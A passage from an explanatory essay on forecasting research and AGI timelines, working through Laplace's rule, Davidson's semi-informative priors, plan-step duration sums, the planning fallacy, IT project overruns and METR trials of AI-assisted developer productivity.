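The new rate will have to be estimated from very little data. People and AI systems solved a quarter of Bloom's problems in under three months. If that pace continued, they would solve 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% of the remaining 51 within a year, compared with 0.6% at the old rate. The 68% is probably too high, because one release accounts for many of the solutions and the problems solved first were probably the easiest. Human effort is changing as well. Noga Alon, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no longer any point.

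It is safer to combine several possible rates. When the hazard rate differs from year to year, the chance that a problem is still open is exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)), where each h is one year's rate. For one of the 51 remaining problems, a forecaster might use these invented rates and weights:

| Possibility | Weight | Hazard rate in years 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of a solution within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
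| The October burst was a one-off | 20% | 0.006, 0.006, 0.006 | 2% |
| A steady, higher rate | 50% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 45% |
| Models keep improving | 30% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 75% |

The weighted chance is 0.20 × 2% + 0.50 × 45% + 0.30 × 75% ≈ 45%. The weights are guesses, but Epoch plans to run each new model on the same fixed list of problems, and those results can be used to correct the weights. If the next two or three models solve nothing new, the first row should get more weight.

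The jump in the rate for mathematics is a reason to distrust a pre-2025 rate when forecasting machine learning milestones, but not a reason to use the new mathematics rate instead. A computer can check a proof soon after an AI system writes it, but testing a new training method requires experiments that may take months.

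## Estimating the time to something never yet achieved

The Kaplan–Meier estimator needs at least one finished case. If nobody has reached a milestone, the surviving share stays at 1 however long the data run, which puts the chance of success next year at zero. That estimate would have been wrong for powered flight in 1902, and it is wrong for AGI too. A forecaster needs a rule that gives an unprecedented event some chance and lowers that chance as failures accumulate.

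### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

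(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the share of successes we would get after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials. For something that has failed for n years, the chance of success next year is 1 / (n + 2). To find the chance of failing for another m years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure, and nearly all the terms cancel:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

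Davidson applied the rule to AGI. If 1956 was the first year of effort, research had failed for 65 years by the end of 2020. Under the rule, the chance of failing for 16 more years, until the end of 2036, was therefore 66/82 ≈ 80%, so the chance of success by then was about 20%.

He doesn't trust the 20%, because the same rule would have given absurd answers in 1956. With no failures yet (n = 0), it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 1 − 1/11 ≈ 91% within ten years. Even the Dartmouth group, which hoped for a significant advance in one summer, didn't claim AGI was that likely. Only failures lower the rule's estimate, so an estimate that starts far too high is still too high after 65 of them.

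Davidson compares this to guessing how long a new building will stand. Laplace's rule roughly implies that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again, so a month-old building should come down in about another month. We expect it to stand much longer because we have seen other buildings. The rule is reasonable only when the time so far is our main evidence.

The rule's other fault is that its answer depends on the unit of time. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/12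 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

They used the same rule and the same data but started from different assumptions. Before using any data, the first seismologist's method gave a quiet decade a 50% chance, and her assistant's gave it 1/11, or about 9%.

### A version without units

We can remove the unit by making the trials ever shorter. Divide each year into k trials. After T years without success there have been kT failures, and the next t years contain kt more trials. The formula above then gives the chance of no success in those t years:

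(kT + 1) / (kT + kt + 1)

As k grows, the 1s stop mattering, and the result approaches T / (T + t), which is the same as

1 / (1 + t/T)

For the earthquake region, this is 1 / (1 + 10/10) = 50%, whether we measure in decades or days. The choice of rule matters less once there have been several successes. Chile has had 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1906, and Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of another before 2030 at 56% with their version and about 60% with Laplace's rule and yearly trials.

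The new version still has the first fault. For AGI it gives 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20% by 2036, as before. A month after any project begins, it gives an even chance of success in the second month. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and both conditions hold for most new research programmes.

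### Davidson's model

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption that the chance of success is constant but unknown, and replaces the 50% with a figure taken from past cases. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is a probability held before considering certain evidence, which here is everything about how AI works and how good it has become. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that AGI still hasn't arrived.

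The model has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability*, 1/X, is the chance of success in the first trial.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. With a larger v, each failure lowers the estimate less.
- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. Earlier failures carry almost no information about the chance of success afterwards.
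- The *trial definition* is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in computing power.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 / (X + n/v). With one virtual success this is 1 / (X + n), and the same cancelling as before gives the chance of success within m more trials:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson's central choice is X = 300, with calendar years as trials, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 / (300 + 65 + 16 − 1) = 16/380 ≈ 4.2%. The 65 years without AGI had lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. Such a small drop is reasonable, because somebody who started with X = 300 would have given 65 straight years of failure a probability of 299/364, or 82%.

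With one virtual success, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first X − 1 trials. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 1.5% needs X = 1,000, so in 1956 they would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about a thousand years. The failures since then can't justify an estimate as low as 1.5% on their own.

The table applies the formula to several values of X. The last column assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

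| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.7% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

### Why the estimate fell between 2020 and 2026

For X = 300, the new calculation is 10 / (300 + 71 + 10 − 1) = 10/380 ≈ 2.6%. The denominator is unchanged because six years have moved from m to n, so the whole fall comes from having ten years left instead of 16. The chance for the next single year has hardly changed, from 1/365 to 1/371, and a new 16-year forecast, to the end of 2042, would give 16/386 ≈ 4.1%.

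So the model counts the years from 2021 to 2026 only as six failures, and its forecast would be the same if no AI system had improved in that time. But AI systems did improve, disproving long-standing conjectures and getting nearly everything right on tests they had failed a year or two earlier. Even a forecaster who finds Kokotajlo's 27% chance of expert-level AI by 2028 far too high would have trouble defending 2.6% by 2036.

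Davidson acknowledged that his method ignores the state of AI. When he wrote the report, he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were clearly far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low. He suggests starting with the method's result and then considering whether other evidence suggests a higher or lower figure. If a field has good measures of how far it is from the goal and how fast it is progressing, he thinks extrapolating from those is better.

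### How the reference classes limit X

If 1/X is the chance of success in the first year, a forecaster can calculate X from a known success rate. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a quarter of hard computer-science problems are solved within 20 years, so 20 / (X + 19) = 0.25 and X = 61. His four reference classes mostly give limits rather than exact figures because the data are poor.

Davidson bases a lower limit for the first-trial probability on ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, a class that includes the 11 advances with a median of 75 years. He thinks such a field should be given at least a 3% chance of success in a century, which implies a lower limit of about 1/3000. His cautious estimate for the class is 25% in a century, or 1/300, and his optimistic estimate is 50% in 50 years, or 1/50.

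How often past developments transformed work and society sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the things that could do so. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the longer report, Davidson suggests two past examples, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is 1 in 5,000 a year, which would make AGI soon look very unlikely. But technology advances much faster now than it did for most of that time. If the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the limit rises to 1 in 130 a year.

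The technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 set another upper limit on the starting yearly chance. If ten of them are transformative and we expect fewer than 0.5 to arrive within a decade, each has less than a 5% chance per decade, or roughly 0.5% a year. A technology that began at 1/100 would be down to 0.5% a year after a century of failure, so Davidson sets the limit at 1/100. If we expect fewer than 0.25 arrivals, the limit is 1/300. Mathematical conjectures, with their yearly chance of 1 in 170, give a direct estimate, but he considers them the least like AGI.

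He combined these by judgment into a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. His central estimate of 1/300 is at the cautious end of what his most relevant class suggests, and he says the right figure is "perhaps higher". Someone who gave the conjectures more weight, or worried less about missing failures, could reasonably choose 1/150, which gives 16/230 ≈ 7% instead of 4.2%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but in Davidson's report, 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would mean X = 25 and a 16/105 ≈ 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

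### Virtual successes and the start date

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance falls to 1/600. With one it falls to 1/150, and with ten only to 1/105. Davidson finds the fall to 1/600 much too large. If the yearly chance were 1/100, 50 failures in a row would have a probability of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, so they shouldn't lower the estimate that much. He finds the fall to 1/105 too small. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300, this choice only moves the result between 3.6% and 4.2%.

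Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped connect the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, we could be confident in the first estimate and use many virtual successes. Because the possible classes differ so much, we should use fewer. Sevilla and Erdil still want a more rigorous treatment of this choice, which matters more for distant dates. At X = 100, going from 1 to 0.5 virtual successes lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

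The start date also has little effect when X is large. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result from 4.2% to 4.8% at X = 300, and from 8.9% to 12% at X = 100. Davidson gives 2000 as roughly the year when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have.

A critic could argue that the count of failed years should instead start in 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate their work since the first societies. After nearly 7,000 years of failure, the chance of success by 2036 would be about 0.2% for any first-trial probability above 1/1000. Davidson replies that far less technological progress happened in a year of antiquity than in a modern one. When he weights the years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the time before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a chance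 of about 3%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Measuring trials in calendar years doesn't account for how fast a field is growing. Davidson therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort needed. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth would concentrate most of the probability in a short period, and he sees no reason to expect that.

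He sets the first-trial probability so that a field with typical growth gets the same forecast as before. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, AI gets ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical field.

We can reproduce his result by converting AI's years into typical years. The 65 years of failure count as about 161, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance by 2036 is then 40 / (300 + 161 + 40 − 1) = 8%, nearly twice the calendar-year figure. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but at X = 300 the added failures lower the estimate only a little, so the numerator grows by a factor of 2.5 while the denominator grows by only a third.

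For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train one AI system. Davidson starts with the amount a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, computation was 10¹¹ times cheaper and training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, so the largest amount had grown by 17.7 powers of ten. He assumes that by 2036 the price will fall another hundredfold and the largest training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion, which adds 3.3 or 6.3 powers of ten.

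He also has to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. His central assumption is that one doubling of researcher-years is equivalent to five doublings of computation. A typical field takes 16.5 years to double its researcher-years, so each tenfold increase in computation (3.3 doublings) is equivalent to about 11 typical years.

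| Largest training run by 2036 | Past failures, in typical years | Further trials by 2036, in typical years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 193 | 37 | 37/529 ≈ 7% |
| $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 69/561 ≈ 12% |

Davidson raises his central figure for computation to 15% by averaging in three estimates from biology. The highest, 22%, assumes that AGI will need between 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and 10⁴¹, a rough figure for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, with each power of ten in between equally likely. He admits that such estimates depart from the spirit of the method, since his isolated forecaster wasn't supposed to know anything about how to build AGI.

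The spending assumptions are also out of date. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, and running 100,000 for three months would cost about $216 million even at a hypothetical price of one dollar per GPU-hour. Spending has almost certainly passed the lower assumption for 2036 ten years early, so anyone using this version today needs new forecasts of spending and prices.

### From 4% to 8%

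Davidson gets a single forecast by weighting the different versions of the model and assigning some probability to AGI being impossible. He does this three times, with cautious, central and bold inputs.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
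| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

A plain weighted average of the central figures is 0.3 × 4.2% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 8.2%. Davidson calculates 7.5%, which he reports as about 8%. His figure is lower partly because he reduces the weight of any version that made AGI by 2020 likely.

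This reweighting matters most when the versions differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these, the chances of 65 years of failure are 9/74 ≈ 12%, 99/164 ≈ 60% and 999/1064 ≈ 94%. Multiplying the equal weights by these chances and rescaling gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

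The low end of the 1% to 18% range combines several cautious choices, and the high end combines several bold ones. Davidson considers both ends quite extreme, and the range isn't a confidence interval. He also ran the central case for people who thought in 2021 that AGI within five years was out of the question. Assuming AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%, for the same reason that 4.2% fell to 2.6%.

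### If AGI is impossible

The model implies that success will come eventually if effort keeps growing, unless it includes some probability that success is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and uses X = 300 otherwise. The 65 years of failure were certain if AGI is impossible and had an 82% chance otherwise. The probability that AGI is impossible therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

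The effect is much larger for someone who started out optimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, 65 years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%. Davidson thinks those years can't be such strong evidence of impossibility, and he takes this as a good reason to distrust first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

Another worry is that the method would give a sizeable chance to anything people have ever wanted, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different for alchemy. Alchemists started much earlier, few people work on the problem now, and a forecaster might assign a high probability to its being impossible. He argues that this probability should be fairly small for AGI, because most experts think AGI is feasible and human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

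### If research isn't a series of equal trials

The model's most obvious unrealistic assumption is that every trial has the same chance of success. Research builds on earlier research, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997, but in the model the first year of effort is the most likely single year for success. Davidson discusses this objection in the report and in his reply to Hajek and Strasser's review.

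One of his answers is to start the count later, perhaps in 1966, though he concedes that the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped from zero. A better answer is to split AGI into parts that people have to solve separately. If there are two independent parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of solving both within a century is (100/199)² ≈ 25%, about the same as for a single task with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

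The chance that both parts were finished by the end of 2020 is (65/164)² ≈ 15.7%, and by the end of 2036 it is (81/180)² ≈ 20.3%. Given that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, the chance by 2036 is (20.3 − 15.7) / (100 − 15.7) ≈ 5.4%. With 100 parts it is 6.9%. The more realistic model gives a somewhat higher answer than 4.2% because it moves probability from the early years to later ones. Models in which the parts must be finished in sequence behave similarly.

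These results depend on knowing only that at least one part is missing. If we knew that three independent parts had all remained unsolved despite attempts since 1956, the chance of solving all three by 2036 would be only about 0.20³ = 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous 50% for the first year of each. But full independence is also unrealistic. If researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 parts, most people would expect them to solve the last three fairly soon, but in this model the 997 successes don't change the forecast for the rest.

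Davidson replies more broadly that his results depend mainly on the inputs, and that another reasonable model with the same inputs would change them by less than a factor of two. His tests support this, but in all of them he held the chance of success within the first century at about the same value, and most of the disagreement about AGI is over that value. He also makes an exception for models that treat AGI as unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. He thinks such a model would be unreasonable for someone who is deeply uncertain, and he is right about somebody isolated since 1956. But a forecaster who has watched AI systems improve since 2020 may have good grounds for using one.

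## Estimating from the steps of a plan, and correcting for optimism

Davidson's isolated forecaster knows nothing about how to build AGI. A team with a written plan knows much more about its own project, including which experiments have already worked. But adding up the time estimates for a plan's steps usually gives a date that is too early. The total is too low even when the estimate for each step is fair, and most people also underestimate the individual steps.

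### Adding up the steps

To estimate from a plan, the forecaster lists the steps, gives each one a distribution of durations and a chance of failure, and marks which steps run in series, each waiting for the one before. For example, a hypothetical project has three steps in series: preparing data, training a model and running the final experiments. Each step's duration is log-normal, with a median of 3 months and a log-spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration) of 0.7. Each step then has a 10% chance of taking longer than 3 × exp(1.28 × 0.7) ≈ 7.4 months.

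The medians add up to 9 months, but the total has a later median because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. Means do add up, and so do variances if the steps are independent, so we can calculate the total from those:

- The mean of one step is 3 × exp(0.7²/2) ≈ 3.83 months, which makes 11.5 months for three.
- The variance of one step is 3.83² × (exp(0.7²) − 1) ≈ 9.3, which makes 27.9 for three.
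- A log-normal curve with that mean and variance has a log-spread of √ln(1 + 27.9/11.5²) ≈ 0.437.
- Its median is 11.5 × exp(−0.437²/2) ≈ 10.5 months, and its 90th percentile is 10.5 × exp(1.28 × 0.437) ≈ 18 months.

The sum of log-normal steps is only approximately log-normal, but the approximation is close enough here. It gives the team about a 37% chance of finishing within the planned 9 months. With 12 such steps in series, the planned time would be 36 months, and the team would have only about a one in six chance of meeting it.

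The answer also depends on how the steps are connected.

| Assumption about the three steps | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| In series, independent | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| In series, all delayed by the same causes | 9 months | 22 months |
| At the same time, independent | 5.3 months | 10.7 months |
| In series, independent, with failure chances of 10%, 20% and 5% | 13.7 months | None |

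Adding the three pessimistic figures of 7.4 months each gives 22 months, which is right only if the steps go wrong together, for example because of a shortage of chips. In the third row, the project has to wait for its slowest step, so it takes longer than the 3 months of a typical step. In the last row, the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68%, so the project has no 90th-percentile finishing date, just as the seventieth curriculum team had no finishing date.

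Some research steps consist of trying approaches until one works. For these, Google recommends setting a time limit for each approach and estimating its cost and chance of success. If each approach gets two months and has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works within six months is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. This estimate is too high if the approaches are similar, because they may all fail for the same reason.

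### Which step to do first

The order of independent steps doesn't change how long a successful project takes, but it changes how soon a team discovers that a project will fail. Suppose a team needs a large, clean dataset, which takes four months and has a 90% chance of succeeding. It also needs to show that a new training method works at all, which takes one month on a small sample and has a 50% chance of succeeding. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order.

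If the team starts with the dataset, it spends 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 months on average, because it moves on to the method only if the dataset works out. If it starts with the method, it spends 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 months.

More generally, let step A take time t_A and succeed with probability p_A, and likewise for B. Doing A first takes t_A + p_A × t_B on average, and doing B first takes t_B + p_B × t_A. A should go first if

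(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B

A team should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. A step with a 20% chance of failure that takes a month should come before one with a 60% chance that takes a year (5% a month), even though the second is riskier overall. If all the steps are equally risky, the quickest should go first.

This rule assumes that the team learns of a failure only at the end of a step. If a fatal problem is equally likely to turn up at any moment, the failure rate is −ln(p) / t, and the team should start with the step that has the highest rate. The two rules can disagree, as they do for a ten-month step with a 10% chance of success and a two-month step with an 80% chance. Under the first rule, the short step goes first, at 10% a month against 9%. Under the second, the long step goes first, at 23% against 11%, because the team would probably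 see it failing early.

A team often doesn't need to finish a step to find out whether it is feasible. It can inspect a few thousand examples before it builds the full dataset. If one component is hard to build, the team can first test the rest of the system using correct answers in place of that component's output. If the system still performs badly, the component isn't worth building.

The order of the steps also affects how a forecaster should interpret progress. If a team builds the dataset first, finishing it completes four of the five months of work but raises the chance of success only from 45% to 50%. Successfully testing the method first takes just one month and doubles the chance to 90%. Kahneman's textbook team made the mistake of judging its pace by the two easy chapters it had finished.

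### Evidence that people are optimistic

The calculations so far assume that the estimate for each step is unbiased. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners' estimates tend to be too low. They wrote that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules, and often even when underestimating carries a penalty. They attributed this to planners imagining the project going to plan. Each possible delay is unlikely, so planners ignore it, but the chance of at least one delay can be large. With ten independent possible delays that each have a 5% chance, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

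Kahneman and Tversky offered little data on durations. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished their honours theses when they would submit them. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

| What the students had to predict | Average prediction | Submitted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Their most accurate estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
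| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 11% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, or 1.64 times their best estimate. That average leaves out four students who hadn't submitted when the records ended two semesters later, so the true average is longer. About half had submitted by their worst-case date, so that date would have been a reasonable median forecast. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

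In a second experiment, students predicted when they would finish schoolwork and chores that they intended to complete within a week. They were on average 74% sure of their dates for schoolwork, but they met only 37% of them. Telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to look good. Students with an outside deadline had 12.9 days, predicted that they would need 5.9, and took 11.0. The deadline was a much better guide to the finishing date than the student's own prediction, which is another reason to forecast a paper from its conference deadline.

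In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and problems they had had in the past 1%. In later experiments, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Observers overestimated how long other people would take. So a planner should also ask a colleague outside the project for an estimate, though it may be too long.

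These were students working alone on tasks that took days or weeks, which is very different from a laboratory's research programme. But *Backward planning*, a study of another way to make such predictions, cites later research that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

### Overruns in software projects

Evidence on professionals comes mostly from software. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier studies, three of which found that projects ran 22% to 23% over schedule on average. At one company, 106 projects took on average twice as long as estimated. Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen compared 42 projects and found that teams that worked through fixed stages in sequence used 29% more effort than estimated, while teams with flexible methods used 9% more. The methods were not assigned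 at random, so the flexible teams may have had easier projects.

Samples this small contain few extreme cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore collected data on 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. They had estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its organisation had estimated, and projects came in under budget about as often as over. But the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, because a few projects cost far more than estimated. In the worst case, a project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

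The large overruns followed a power law, in which extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate was roughly (x/2)^−1.3. By this formula, about 12% of them cost more than ten times the estimate. A log-normal curve fitted the data worse.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedule data for 962 projects, and the delays had a long tail too, though a thinner one. Their fit implies that among projects more than 8% late, the share that took more than x times as long as planned was (x/1.08)^−2.3, which is 24% for twice as long and 3% for five times. Even if only a third of all projects were more than 8% late, about 1% would take over five times as long as planned. The three-step plan above has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking five times its 9 months, so treating its steps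 as independent probably makes extreme delays look too rare.

The likely reason is that steps affect one another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated IT systems with 300 components each, about half of them with no links to others and one with links to 75. In each run, one random component went over budget, and the overrun spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. Over 5,000 runs, the large overruns again followed a power law. The researchers chose the links and the size of the first overrun, so the simulation shows only that links between components can produce such a pattern. Machine-learning projects have similar links. For example, a mistake in a dataset can force a team to repeat every experiment that used it.

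### Misjudging the effect of AI tools

A planner who expects AI tools to speed up the work may shorten the estimate for every step of the plan. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested such expectations in a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, in large software projects that they had known for about five years. Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for that task.

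The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. Experts in machine learning expected 38% and economists 39%. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. After the study, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long, but they misjudged the effect of a new tool. A plan that allows 76 hours for what used to be 100 hours of work overruns by 57% if the work takes 119 hours.

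The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 39% more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a method suited to a sample of only 16 people and calculated an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes zero. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

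The slowdown is also out of date. In a follow-up with tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable" for that reason.

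The first trial showed that people can't reliably judge how much AI helps them, which is a problem for the obvious alternative of asking them. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it examined. METR suspects that the staff had its earlier findings in mind. If so, feedback about past errors may make people more cautious, but the staff's answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

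A planner who wants to allow for AI's effect on speed should therefore time comparable tasks with and without it. If a project would take 100 hours without AI, and the plan assumes a 24% saving when the true saving is 18%, the work takes 82 hours instead of 76, only 8% over.

### Calculating the uplift

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using the errors in earlier estimates. The forecaster collects similar past projects, divides each one's actual duration by its estimated duration, and sorts the resulting ratios. The forecaster then uses these ratios to find the *uplift*, the percentage to add to the new estimate for a chosen chance of finishing on time.

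Suppose a laboratory has records of ten past projects with ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 5.0, and it plans to finish a new project in 9 months.

- For an even chance of finishing on time, it uses the median ratio, 1.3. The uplift is 30%, and the forecast is 9 × 1.3 ≈ 12 months.
- For an 80% chance, it uses the ratio that eight of the ten projects stayed within, 2.0. The uplift is 100%, and the forecast is 18 months.
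- To budget for many such projects, it uses the mean ratio, 1.75, which gives just under 16 months each.

The uplift applies to an estimate made in the same way as the old ones. If the old estimates were sums of medians, their ratios already include the error from adding medians as well as the planners' optimism, so the forecaster should apply the ratio to the original 9 months rather than the corrected 10.5. A plan that contains a reserve for delays needs a smaller uplift if the old plans had none.

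Abandoned projects belong in the list as well. If the laboratory had also given up on two projects, there would be 12 cases, and the median ratio would rise only to 1.5. A forecast with an 80% chance of being met would change much more, because it would have to cover ten of the 12 cases. That requires a ratio of 5.0, which gives a forecast of 45 months.

Some teams know how long similar projects took but not what their planners had expected. They can use a procedure from Kahneman and Tversky, who illustrated it with the sales of a book. A publisher's expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The expert thinks that he could pick the better seller of two books 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well he can predict sales. The corrected forecast moves only that fraction of the way from the average to his own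 estimate:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

Suppose a team plans to finish a project in 9 months, similar projects took 14 months on average, and the team correctly predicts 75% of the time which of two projects will take longer. The measure is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the forecast is 14 + 0.5 × (9 − 14) = 11.5 months.

Knowing the details of a project narrows the range of possible durations less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the interval for one project is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the project's interval is only 13% narrower. People who set intervals by intuition make them far too narrow. The true value typically fell outside their 98% intervals more than 25% of the time.

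Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding extra time by feel rarely corrects enough, because planners stay too close to their first number. A calculated uplift avoids that problem. But they presented their procedure as a suggestion and hadn't tested it systematically.

### Objections to using past overruns

Overrun data don't come from random samples. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, and only 29 agreed. The researchers suspect that firms willing to share their records manage projects better than the rest, and they had no data on terminated projects. Both gaps probably make the overruns look smaller than they are. A team may also stay within its budget by dropping features, which a budget ratio doesn't show.

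Famous examples are biased in the opposite direction. The Sydney Opera House, which Buehler and colleagues mention, was supposed to take about six years from 1957 but took 16, a ratio of 2.7. People remember it because it was so late, so a forecaster who based an uplift on such cases would add too much time. As with reference classes for durations, the forecaster should decide which cases to include before looking at the results.

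The objection that research differs from construction is harder to answer. Builders have usually built something similar before. Google makes the same contrast between machine learning and ordinary software, where engineers often know most of the tasks in advance. An uplift based on buildings or office software measures how optimistic people are about work they know how to do, and may be of little use for work that could turn out to be impossible.

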